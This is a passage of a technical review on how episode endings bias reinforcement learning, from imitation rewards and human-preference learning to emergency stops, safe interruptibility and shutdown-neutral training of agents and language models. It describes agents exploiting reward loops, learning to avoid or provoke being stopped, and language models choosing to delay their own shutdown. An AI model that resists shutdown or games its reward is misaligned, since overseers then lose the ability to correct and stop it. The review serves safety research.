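When the reward ends, algorithms that penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy can either end the penalty too or continue it. The paper derives a version of each. In the first, which builds on SAC, a constant penalty that ordinary SAC can ignore starts to affect the best policy, because the agent's actions now determine how long the penalty applies.

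The second version learned to control simulated human bodies with up to 90 muscles. The reward favoured low effort, and the constraints covered walking speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force on the ground. The designers raised λ from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps. At its best, the 90-muscle body's walk stayed close to human recordings for 62.9% of each stride, against 64.6% for a specialised method that adjusts the effort penalty during training. The new method trained more steadily and reached its best point after 21 million steps, against 90 million for the specialised one. These figures are averages over three runs, at checkpoints chosen for their high scores.

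The approach suits limits that apply at each moment better than budgets for accumulated cost. If an agent's violations total 50 by the stopping time and λ = 0.2, its chance of surviving is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so another 50 units would barely reduce its expected reward. The paper proves that two policies can have the same survival probability while one has an arbitrarily larger total cost. In CarButton, a test environment with a cost budget, one of the paper's algorithms either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward when λ was fixed. The tasks in that set also include negative rewards, so the researchers had to add a positive constant to the rewards before applying the method.

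### Stopping where a learned model is unreliable

A designer can also end an episode because nobody knows what would happen next. Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020) do this in *MOReL*, a method for learning from a fixed set of recordings without further trials. The method first fits a model of the environment to the recordings, then trains the agent inside that model. The agent may find an action that looks excellent only because the model is wrong about it.

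*MOReL* trains several models on the same data and compares their predictions. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the method treats the action as unknown and sends the agent to an absorbing "halt" state, where it receives a reward of −κ on every step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, that state has a value of −100.

An ordinary termination, with a value of 0, would not be safe here. If every step gives a negative reward, the agent would head for the regions the model covers least, since entering one would stop those negative rewards. A large enough κ makes halting worse than any future the model does cover. However, the agent will also avoid good actions that happen to be missing from the recordings.

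## Imitation, human feedback and curiosity: how episode endings bias learned rewards

A designer who writes a reward can check its sign before training. Many agents instead learn from a reward that a program infers, for example from an expert's recordings or a person's choices between video clips. The sign of an inferred reward often depends on a formula that nobody chose with episode endings in mind, while the end of the episode is still worth exactly 0. The agent may then prolong its episodes or cut them short for reasons unrelated to the expert's behavior or the person's choices.

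### A classifier whose output becomes the reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert from recordings. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell whether a single step (a state and the action taken there) came from the expert or the agent. Its output D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent gets more reward for acting like the expert. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

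Three formulas for the reward are common. With natural logarithms, they give these values:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Combined: log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rank steps in the same order, so they seem interchangeable in a task that never ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that they differ when episodes can end. The positive reward is above zero even for the worst step, so it includes a survival bonus, which the negative reward can't provide because it is below zero even for the best step.

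The combined reward can be positive or negative, but it starts out negative. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so D is low on nearly every step. If D stays at 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an episode that never ends has a discounted return of about −220, so the agent can learn to end its episodes before it learns to imitate the expert at all.

### How looping beats the expert

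Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states: a start, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Another agent moves to the middle, goes back to the start, returns to the middle and then moves to the goal.

Suppose the classifier has learned to separate these two behaviours as well as possible. The move from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D is 0 there. The positive reward is therefore 0.69 for the first move, 1.10 for the final move and 0 for moving back. At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

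- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- one loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop has the higher return because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice and still gets nearly all of the reward for finishing. (The paper gives the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same number, which doesn't change which route is better.) At γ = 0.99, the expert's route would be better only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the final move, but it is 63%. With these rewards, the loop is better at any γ above about 0.73.

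Further training of the classifier may not correct this, because the software caps the reward to keep training stable. Without a cap, if the agent looped forever, it would never make the final move, so D for that move would approach 1 and its reward would grow without limit. If the software keeps 1 − D at or above one in a million, finishing is worth at most 13.8, while continuing to loop from the middle state is worth about 34.

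Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, reach a similar result with an idealised classifier that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal earns R by finishing. If it instead alternates between a wrong action and a right one, it earns R on every second step, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). This loop earns more than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

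### A third of the expert's score without an expert

A bias towards long episodes can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every step. The positive reward was then a constant 0.69, so it contained no information about the expert. The one-legged robot Hopper still learned to score about 1,000 per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score.

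It even outscored behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions. But the experiment kept only every twentieth step of the recordings, which put cloning at a disadvantage. With complete recordings, cloning is competitive with GAIL.

Hopper's own reward includes a survival bonus of 1 per step, and its episodes last up to 1,000 steps. A robot that only stayed upright would therefore also score about 1,000. The robot rewarded by the untrained classifier probably learned little more than to stay upright, so a good score on Hopper is weak evidence that a classifier has learned what the expert does.

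### Learning what the ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues' repair is to stop fixing the ending at 0 and let the classifier judge it. They add an absorbing state to the end of every terminated episode, in the expert's recordings as well as the agent's. An extra input is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and all the other inputs are 0 there. The classifier then assigns the absorbing state a reward like any other, and the return from the final step becomes

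r(final step) + γr(absorbing) + γ²r(absorbing) + …

This removes the advantage of looping in the three-state example. If the absorbing state earns 0.69 per step and the other rewards stay the same, the expert's return is 69.7 and the looping agent's is 69.0, because the expert starts collecting the absorbing reward two steps sooner. With the untrained classifier, the robot no longer gains anything by staying up. If every step earns 0.69 before and after the ending, every policy has a return of 69.3. When the expert never falls, its recordings contain no absorbing states, so the classifier learns to give the state after a fall a reward near 0.

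The infinite sum has a simple closed form, but using it directly made training much less stable. Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the algorithm learn the value of the absorbing state by bootstrapping.

They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to touch one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. The arm failed completely with the positive reward and no special treatment of endings, but it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators with the full method.

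### When an episode can end in several ways

Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state can't distinguish good endings from bad ones. The classifier receives the same input for that state whether the agent reached the goal or stepped into lava. It can still give a bad final step a low reward, but that changes only one reward, while an absorbing state with a reward of 0.69 per step adds 68.6 to the return at γ = 0.99.

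They tested five small grid worlds. In two, only success ends the episode: reaching a goal in an empty room, and reaching one behind a locked door. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode by failing. In "four doors", opening any door ends it, but only the red one counts. In "two doors", the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode regardless. In "lava", touching the lava ends it. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded:

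| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Two doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, untrained classifier | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Combined | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every environment, as the looping argument predicts. With an untrained classifier, the negative reward is a constant penalty per step, and the agent took the quickest exit. This solves the empty room but always fails when the quickest exit is the blue door. With the learned absorbing reward and four doors, the agent succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as picking a door at random.

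Jena and colleagues recommend the combined reward, which they call neutral. In their idealised analysis, a wrong action receives a reward of −R, so an agent that loops just before the goal has a negative return from there on, whatever the discount factor. An agent that ends the episode early with a wrong action also earns less than the expert.

The results are very strong evidence against the positive reward, but weaker evidence that the combined reward is better than the negative one. Each figure comes from 60 test runs of only three trained agents, so the gap between 93% and 97% with four doors could easily be chance. Episodes with four doors were shorter under the negative reward, which is consistent with the agent sometimes taking the nearest door. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the absorbing-state method, built on PPO instead of a replay buffer. A designer keeping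 that method could give each kind of ending its own label, so that the classifier could distinguish lava from the goal.

Another way to avoid rewarding survival is to give the reward only once, at the end of the episode. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) does this, partly for that reason, using a classifier that judges complete episodes. Even with this reward, plain GAIL could not solve any of the paper's four grid-world levels, in which agents follow written instructions. As the agent improved, the classifier was still trained to label its successful episodes as non-expert, which lowered the reward for success. Correcting the bias from endings therefore doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

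### The opposite result on walking robots

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on standard simulated robots and found that the positive reward worked best among the three common ones. These are the scores with PPO and five recorded episodes, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level:

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
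|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Combined | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The reward formula hardly matters in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes always run for a fixed number of steps. In the other four tasks, an early ending usually means a fall, and the choice of formula determines success or failure. This is good evidence that the reward's sign matters because episodes can end early.

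Wang concludes that the bias towards survival may be less widespread than earlier work suggested. But these tasks mostly reward survival, so the bias was unlikely to do harm in them. In Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, which reward finishing, the positive and negative rewards rank in the opposite order. How well the combined reward performs depends on the algorithm as well as the task. On BipedalWalker, it did well with TD3 and poorly with PPO.

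A positive reward can also fail. A reward of D, which runs from 0 to 1, worked on all six robots, but e^D, which runs from 1 to 2.72, failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2D. Because e^D gives at least 1 even for a step that looks nothing like the expert's, it probably acts like the oversized survival bonus that led Reda and colleagues' robots to balance without walking.

### Diagnostic tests and fixed-length benchmarks

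A researcher who tests an algorithm only on tasks that favour its bias won't notice the bias. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) therefore includes a pair of tests that differ only in the sign of the true reward. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or enter a third state, which ends the episode. It should keep moving in EarlyTerm+, where every step earns +1, and end the episode at once in EarlyTerm−, where every step earns −1.

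They ran three public implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A researcher could therefore get opposite results from GAIL depending on which implementation they used.

Many researchers prefer to remove early endings from their tests. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, argues that a hand-designed ending gives away much of the task. The episode ends when the pole falls in CartPole and when the car reaches a hilltop in MountainCar, so an algorithm can solve either one by learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward. According to the documentation, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* doesn't fix this, because it only lets all algorithms exploit the same clue equally well. The library's paper, *imitation*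 (2022), also notes that varying episode lengths have confounded earlier evaluations.

By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or a similar algorithm on such a task. They can override the check, for example to study the bias itself, or when the ending is trivial and the task is hard. A robot hand solving a Rubik's cube would still have almost everything to learn if its episodes ended whenever it dropped the cube. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from single steps and can't exploit the length of an episode. A sister project, seals, provides fixed-length versions of common robot tasks, along with the EarlyTerm tests.

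The documentation acknowledges that training is often slower with fixed-length episodes. A fixed-length benchmark also can't show how an algorithm will behave in a real task that ends early. Because the two kinds of test measure different things, researchers should test new algorithms on both the EarlyTerm pair and fixed-length tasks.

### Learning from a person's comparisons

Episode endings can also reveal the task when people supply the feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A neural network learned the reward from people's choices between pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. If the robot's episodes had ended when it fell, the agent could have learned to stay upright without human feedback.

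They therefore removed all episodes of varying length. For the robots, they replaced each early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn about this penalty from comparisons. In the Atari games, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal of this, so its experience formed one continuous episode. (The paper's list of standard Atari settings still includes ending an episode at each lost life, which is hard to reconcile with this description.) The missing information came from the human judges, who were told that a clip showing the player dying was "definitely bad" and that one beginning after the death counted as average play.

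Removing the endings also avoided a mathematical problem. The method assumes that the probability of preferring one clip depends on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If both clips last 25 steps, adding 1 to every reward raises both totals by 25 and leaves the difference unchanged. Comparing clips of equal length therefore cannot determine what constant to add to every reward, as Bewley and colleagues also found with their simulated jet. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero. If the episodes could have ended, this shift would have made ending attractive to any agent that expected to do worse than average.

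Freire and colleagues tested an implementation of the method that compared clips of equal length and ignored episode endings. In the EarlyTerm tasks, every step has the same reward, so every comparison was a tie and the network learned nothing. The agent kept its random initial reward and either matched the expert or failed, depending on the random seed.

A designer can determine the constant c by including clips in which the episode ends partway through, as Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022. The remaining steps are spent in the absorbing state, where the reward is fixed at 0. Suppose one clip shows three steps of play and another shows one step followed by two in the absorbing state. Adding c to every reward for play raises the first total by 3c and the second by only c, so the person's choice between the clips helps determine c. This assumes the person also counts the time after the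 ending as worth 0.

The remedy works only partly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers people who judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The network then learns a score that should be 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. If the score is exact, an agent can use it as its reward without any bias from endings, but small errors bring the bias back. If going round some loop scores +0.01 in total and there is no discounting, the agent can earn an unlimited amount by never finishing. If every loop scores below 0, the agent has to end the episode somewhere.

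Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on 90 grid worlds. They compared an agent that used the score as a reward with one that simply chose the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop predicted which did better in 73 of them. Adding clips with endings moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but not to 0, so an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remained.

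### Curiosity and the fear of death

The curious agent in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) receives no outside feedback. Its reward is the error in its own prediction of what will happen next, so it seeks out situations it can't yet predict. A squared error is never negative, so if death ended the episode, the agent would have a reason to stay alive that was unrelated to curiosity. Burda and colleagues note that in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score.

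They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal and bootstrapped across every death, as described in the section "Death is not the end". When the agent dies, it then loses only the difference between the value of the state it was in and the value of the game's opening. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because a death sent them back to an opening they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more varied the longer the player survives, so staying alive is also more interesting.

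Curious agents outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the study's 48 Atari games, depending on how they processed the images. The agents had no end signal, so an automatic penalty for dying can't explain their success. But the game designers' choice to send losing players back to the beginning still helped. If a game reset the player to somewhere new each time, a curious agent might learn to die on purpose.

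### Recent methods that depend on the ending

Imitation researchers haven't settled on a reward that works for every kind of ending. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, still choose the reward's sign by hand. They improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots, by training a smaller policy to adjust its actions. The learned reward is positive when an action resembles the expert's, so a robot could collect more reward by never completing its task. To prevent this, they subtract the highest reward in the demonstrations and clip the result so that every reward is negative.

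The success rate rose from 14% to 92% on a threading task, but only from 22% to 27% on assembling nuts. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the negative sign contributed. The negative sign suits tasks in which only success ends the episode, as it did here. If dropping an object also ended the episode, the same reward would encourage a struggling robot to drop it.

*TW-CRL* (2025) instead treats endings as evidence about what to reward. It learns from episodes that end in clear success or failure, and distinguishes goal states from "trap states". If a task has no such endings, it sorts episodes by whether their total return exceeds a threshold. Using endings this way would count as a leak in a benchmark, but there may be no reason to ignore them when the goal is a working robot.

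*Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals without a written reward, by contrasting the futures that follow different actions. These agents learn how likely one future state is relative to others, but not how much of the future a crash has cut off, so they overestimate the value of dangerous actions. Martin and colleagues' theoretical agent treats missing probability as death with a reward of 0, whereas this method leaves it out of the comparison.

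The paper's correction estimates the share of the discounted future that the agent will survive and adds the logarithm of that share to the score that the policy maximises. If the share is 90% after one action and 50% after another, the penalties are 0.11 and 0.69. The corrected agents survived more often and reached more goals in navigation and walking tasks, using only a signal of whether each episode had ended in failure. The method still counts an episode that reaches its time limit as survived, even if the agent was about to crash.

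## When a person ends the episode: emergency stops and shutdown

When a person stops a robot, the training software has to record the stop as a termination or a truncation. The designer usually wants the robot to avoid whatever made the person stop it, rather than the stop itself. The label can determine which one the robot learns to avoid.

### A stop that deters without a penalty

Pronovost and colleagues start with a policy that has some idea of the task, called the prior policy, and improve it using only emergency stops. The agent receives −1 when the supervisor stops it and 0 on every other step. It also receives a small penalty for acting differently from the prior policy. The supervisor is a program that usually stops the agent when its action is clearly worse than the one a fully trained policy would choose.

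To isolate the effect of the ending, the researchers set the reward for a stop to 0 as well. The task was Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land safely. With no reward to pursue, the agent should have kept to the prior policy. But in this experiment they recorded each stop as a termination, and the agent changed its behaviour to avoid stops, with its rate of successful landings falling sharply.

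Termination still reduced the agent's return because its objective contained two other terms, both of which stop when the episode ends. One is the entropy reward for random actions that soft actor-critic always adds. The other is higher when the prior policy would probably have chosen the same action. If together they add just +0.01 per step, continuing forever gives a discounted return of 1 at γ = 0.99, so termination reduces the return by about as much as the explicit penalty that the experiment had removed.

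In the idealised version of the method, the two terms cancel for an agent that follows the prior policy exactly, so it would lose no reward from a termination. The cancellation requires equal weights on both terms and the prior policy's true probabilities. In practice, the algorithm tuned the entropy weight automatically, and the researchers replaced the true probabilities with an approximation that trained more stably. The sum of the two terms was presumably positive, since a negative sum would have made the agent seek stops.

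The remedy is to record the stop as a truncation and bootstrap from the next state, as at a training time limit. Pronovost and colleagues tuned the method's warm-up period until performance stayed stable during training with zero reward. With truncation and the −1 reward restored, the agent landed successfully 99% of the time.

Truncation removes the unintended penalty, but the agent still doesn't see what would have happened after the stop. False alarms therefore do more damage than missed stops. The agent still landed 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop. It landed only 61% of the time when false alarms interrupted about 99% of otherwise good episodes, because it rarely saw the end of a flight.

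### The lander that never lands

Even from a correctly recorded stop, the agent can learn only what not to do. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander only if it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, an earlier method that learns from stops alone, the lander avoided stops by staying away from the ground, and it never landed. With the new method, RIFT, it did land, because the prior policy already contained information about landing.

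How much an agent can learn from being stopped depends on how strict the supervisor is. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, only one behaviour avoids being stopped, so avoiding stops is the same as doing the task. If the supervisor stops only one action in one state, almost any behaviour is allowed. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among the allowed behaviours can be right for every possible task, so the agent needs some other source of information about the task.

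RIFT gets it from the prior policy, and this dependence is also its main weakness. When the prior policy had learned only from stops, it succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. Some RIFT landers also crashed when the supervisor monitored only their horizontal movement, because it didn't stop them for hitting the ground. All these supervisors were programs, and people are less consistent. RIFT does seem able to handle slow reactions. When each stop came 32 steps late, it still landed 99% of the time, while RLIF's rate fell from 62% to 1%.

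### Stops as evidence of what the observer dislikes

Sometimes the designer does want the agent to avoid being stopped. A passenger who keeps ending rides early is unhappy with the driving, but may not be able to say exactly why. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) treat the stop as a real termination and use it to infer what the observer dislikes.

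In their model, every action in every state has a cost to the observer, which the agent can't see. The costs accumulate, and at each step the observer ends the episode with probability

1/(1 + e^(b − C))

where C is the total cost so far and b measures the observer's patience. With b = 5, the chance of a stop is 0.7% per step for a spotless driver, 12% once the total reaches 3, and 50% once it reaches 5. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

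The same stretch of road is therefore worth less to a driver who has already annoyed the passenger. As with a hidden clock, an agent that sees only the road can't tell whether this has happened. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that adding the accumulated cost to the state is enough, so the agent doesn't need the rest of its history.

The agent first has to estimate the costs, and it learns from every step of an episode, including those on which the observer lets it continue. The main theoretical result is that the error in each estimated cost shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many visits halve it. For an algorithm built on these estimates, the total shortfall from the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. Learning is slow if the observer almost never or almost always stops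 the agent, because one more mistake then hardly changes the probability of being stopped.

A practical version, TermPG, estimates the costs with three neural networks and uses the lowest estimate. It multiplies future rewards by the estimated chance of not being stopped, which takes the place of a fixed discount factor. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested it in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger secretly disliked it when the car collected coins. In another, five people marked where they would have ended a ride because of "continual discomfort", and a model trained on 512 of these endings played the passenger. The third column below is a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, in which the observer disliked certain paddle positions. The figures are average rewards over five training runs:

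| Method | Coins | Human discomfort | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary training with a memory | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| TermPG without the stop probability in the discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The fixed penalty helped with human discomfort but did not show the agent which of its earlier actions had caused the stop. The last row suggests that much of TermPG's advantage comes from giving the learning algorithm information about how likely the episode is to continue.

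Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and earning reward are aligned, because an agent that survives longer can collect more. This is true in their model, where every reward lies between 0 and 1. If each step gave a negative reward instead, the agent would benefit from being stopped early, and it could use an accurate model of the passenger's patience to provoke a stop.

A more basic objection is that the method gives the agent an incentive to avoid being stopped, whatever the reason for the stop. This is harmless in the model, because the observer follows a fixed rule and the agent can lower the chance of a stop only by behaving better. The scores also count only the driving reward, so they don't directly measure whether passengers would be more comfortable.

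### Learning as though nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, want an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. The requirement not to seek interruptions rules out the agents with only negative rewards that Martin and colleagues describe. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such agents shut themselves down immediately if they can.

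Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, so it should work outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, for a reward of 0. Outdoor work therefore earns an average of at most 0.5, and the rescues unintentionally teach the robot to stay inside.

The first part of the solution is to describe an interruption as a temporary change of policy rather than an event in the environment. The robot behaves as if it had decided to stop, and the training data record the forced action as its own. An agent is safely interruptible if, however often it is interrupted, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

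Whether an agent meets this definition depends on its learning target. Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, differ in one term:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next state)

Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about the best behaviour while the robot does something else. If a person forces the robot to stand still, Q-learning still updates the value of the previous action as if the best action came next. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of what actually happened, including the interruption.

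Orseau and Armstrong show how interruptions affect Sarsa and Q-learning differently, using an example with two positions and γ = 0.5. In the first position, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second for a reward of 1. In the second, it can earn another 1, but a person may interrupt and force an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If an interruption happens at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first position, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move. Sarsa needs only a small fix, which is that after an interruption its target should use an action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

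Q-learning's indifference depends on how the software records the stop. If the software records that the robot tried to carry a box and ended up indoors with no reward, Q-learning will learn that carrying boxes often fails. If the software marks the stop as a termination, the target is just r, without the term that made Q-learning indifferent.

The guarantee also has a practical drawback, which is that a stop must sometimes have no effect. The agent has to keep trying every action in every state, including the states where people always interrupt it. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a stop at step t takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the stop is 90% reliable after about 22,000 steps and 99% reliable only after about 10⁴³ steps. A smaller c makes the stop reliable sooner but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong leave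 open whether the reliability can rise faster.

They do extend the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. But they don't know whether it holds for methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. They also point out that indifference is the wrong goal for a planned shutdown. A robot that someone switches off at two every morning should first put down what it is carrying, but an agent that expects no interruptions has no reason to do so.

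### Comparing only runs of equal length

An agent can be indifferent to interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's sense and still prefer a long episode to a short one when it can choose between them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose to remove that preference too. Their agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. It picks the better of two runs that both end at step 100, but chooses at random between a run that ends at step 100 and one that ends at step 200, however good either is. A survival bonus or a step cost therefore has no effect on its choices.

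To train this, Thornley and colleagues have the agent repeat the same task many times and pay it less for a length that it has already chosen often. On the i-th attempt, the reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the agent's score and m is the best possible score for a run of the chosen length. The agent has chosen that length n times before, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing c by m gives 1 for any perfect run, short or long. Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent's first four runs were all long, a perfect fifth run earns 0.81 if it is long and 1.23 if it is short. Over many runs, the agent earns the most by choosing both lengths equally often and scoring as high as it can in each.

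The first experiments used simple agents that store their choices in a table. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks, again in small grid worlds with coins to collect. In one grid world, the run ends after two steps, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. Stepping on a button adds a third step, which lets the agent reach a coin worth 4.

Neutrality is 0 when the agent always chooses the same length and 1 when it chooses two lengths equally often. On new grids, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, and agents with the new reward scored about 0.75, or a split of roughly 79 to 21. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length, 74% against 64% to 67%. Ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the new reward seems to have helped agents cope with grids they hadn't seen.

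The same researchers trained four language models on written scenarios in which the model chose when it would be shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. Ordinary training left neutrality below 0.06, while the new reward raised it to between 0.65 and 0.88. When two options had the same shutdown time, the models still almost always chose the one with better work.

A harder test measured whether this indifference carries over to uncertain shutdown times. In one scenario, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. It can put effort into raising the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work then scores 2 points less in either case. Doing so raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises its score should do it. A neutral agent should refuse, since its work gets worse whether the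 shutdown comes early or late.

The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the new reward lowered the share of answers in which models paid by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The drop was 17 to 27 points when paying brought only a small gain. The paper's first version had reported a stronger effect, with one model's average probability of paying falling from 62% to 30%. The researchers then found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results, so they repeated the tests with larger models and random orders. In the corrected results, the new reward still reduced paying in all four models, but the tests measured answers to written questions, and the models still paid in many of them.

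### The cost of indifference

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that longer runs are often better, and an agent that can't prefer them will do worse work. He calls this loss a "safety tax". In the grid with the button, an ordinary agent always presses it and collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the far coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51.

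Thorstad notes that the number of lost coins has no upper limit. The loss approaches half of what the agent could have collected when there are two possible run lengths, and 90% when there are ten and only the longest is worth much. The measure of usefulness in these experiments does not capture this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

Thorstad likens the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying their taxes. That person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores how its actions affect how long it will run.

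Cullen and colleagues accept that the total score would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. They reject it as a training target because an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs, and they expect such agents to be prone to resisting shutdown. The loss also depends on the agent being able to affect when the run ends. If it can't, a neutral agent does its best in the time it gets. The loss is greatest in tasks where the agent itself should decide whether more time is worth taking.

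## Language models: length limits, turn limits and the decision to stop

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ends it by producing a stop token. In reinforcement learning terms, the response is an episode, the text so far is the state, each token is an action, and the stop token is a termination that the agent chooses. When developers train models on mathematics or programming, they usually give a single reward at the end, after a program has checked the final answer.

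Such a reward does not penalize length. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers commonly set γ to 1, so a correct answer earns the same return after 15,000 tokens as after 500. Suppose a model would be right 70% of the time if it answered immediately and 75% of the time if it first checked its work. Checking would then raise its expected return, however long the check took.

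A token limit changes this. If there is a 10% chance that the check hits the limit and the unfinished answer scores 0, checking gives the model a 0.9 × 75% = 67.5% chance of a reward, so it does better to answer now.

Developers set length limits to save time and computing costs. Reaching the limit is a truncation, since a few hundred more tokens might have led to the right answer. But the checking program finds no final answer, so it usually gives the response the same score as a wrong answer.

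### Punishing, masking and penalising gradually

In robot training, the remedy for a time limit is to bootstrap from the value of the last state. Many developers train language models with an algorithm that has no value estimates to bootstrap from, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

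Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If the advantage is negative, the update makes all of them less likely, including any in sound reasoning steps.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compares three treatments of unfinished answers. The default is to punish them like wrong answers. The alternatives are to mask them, leaving them out of the update, or to apply a penalty that grows as the response nears the length limit.

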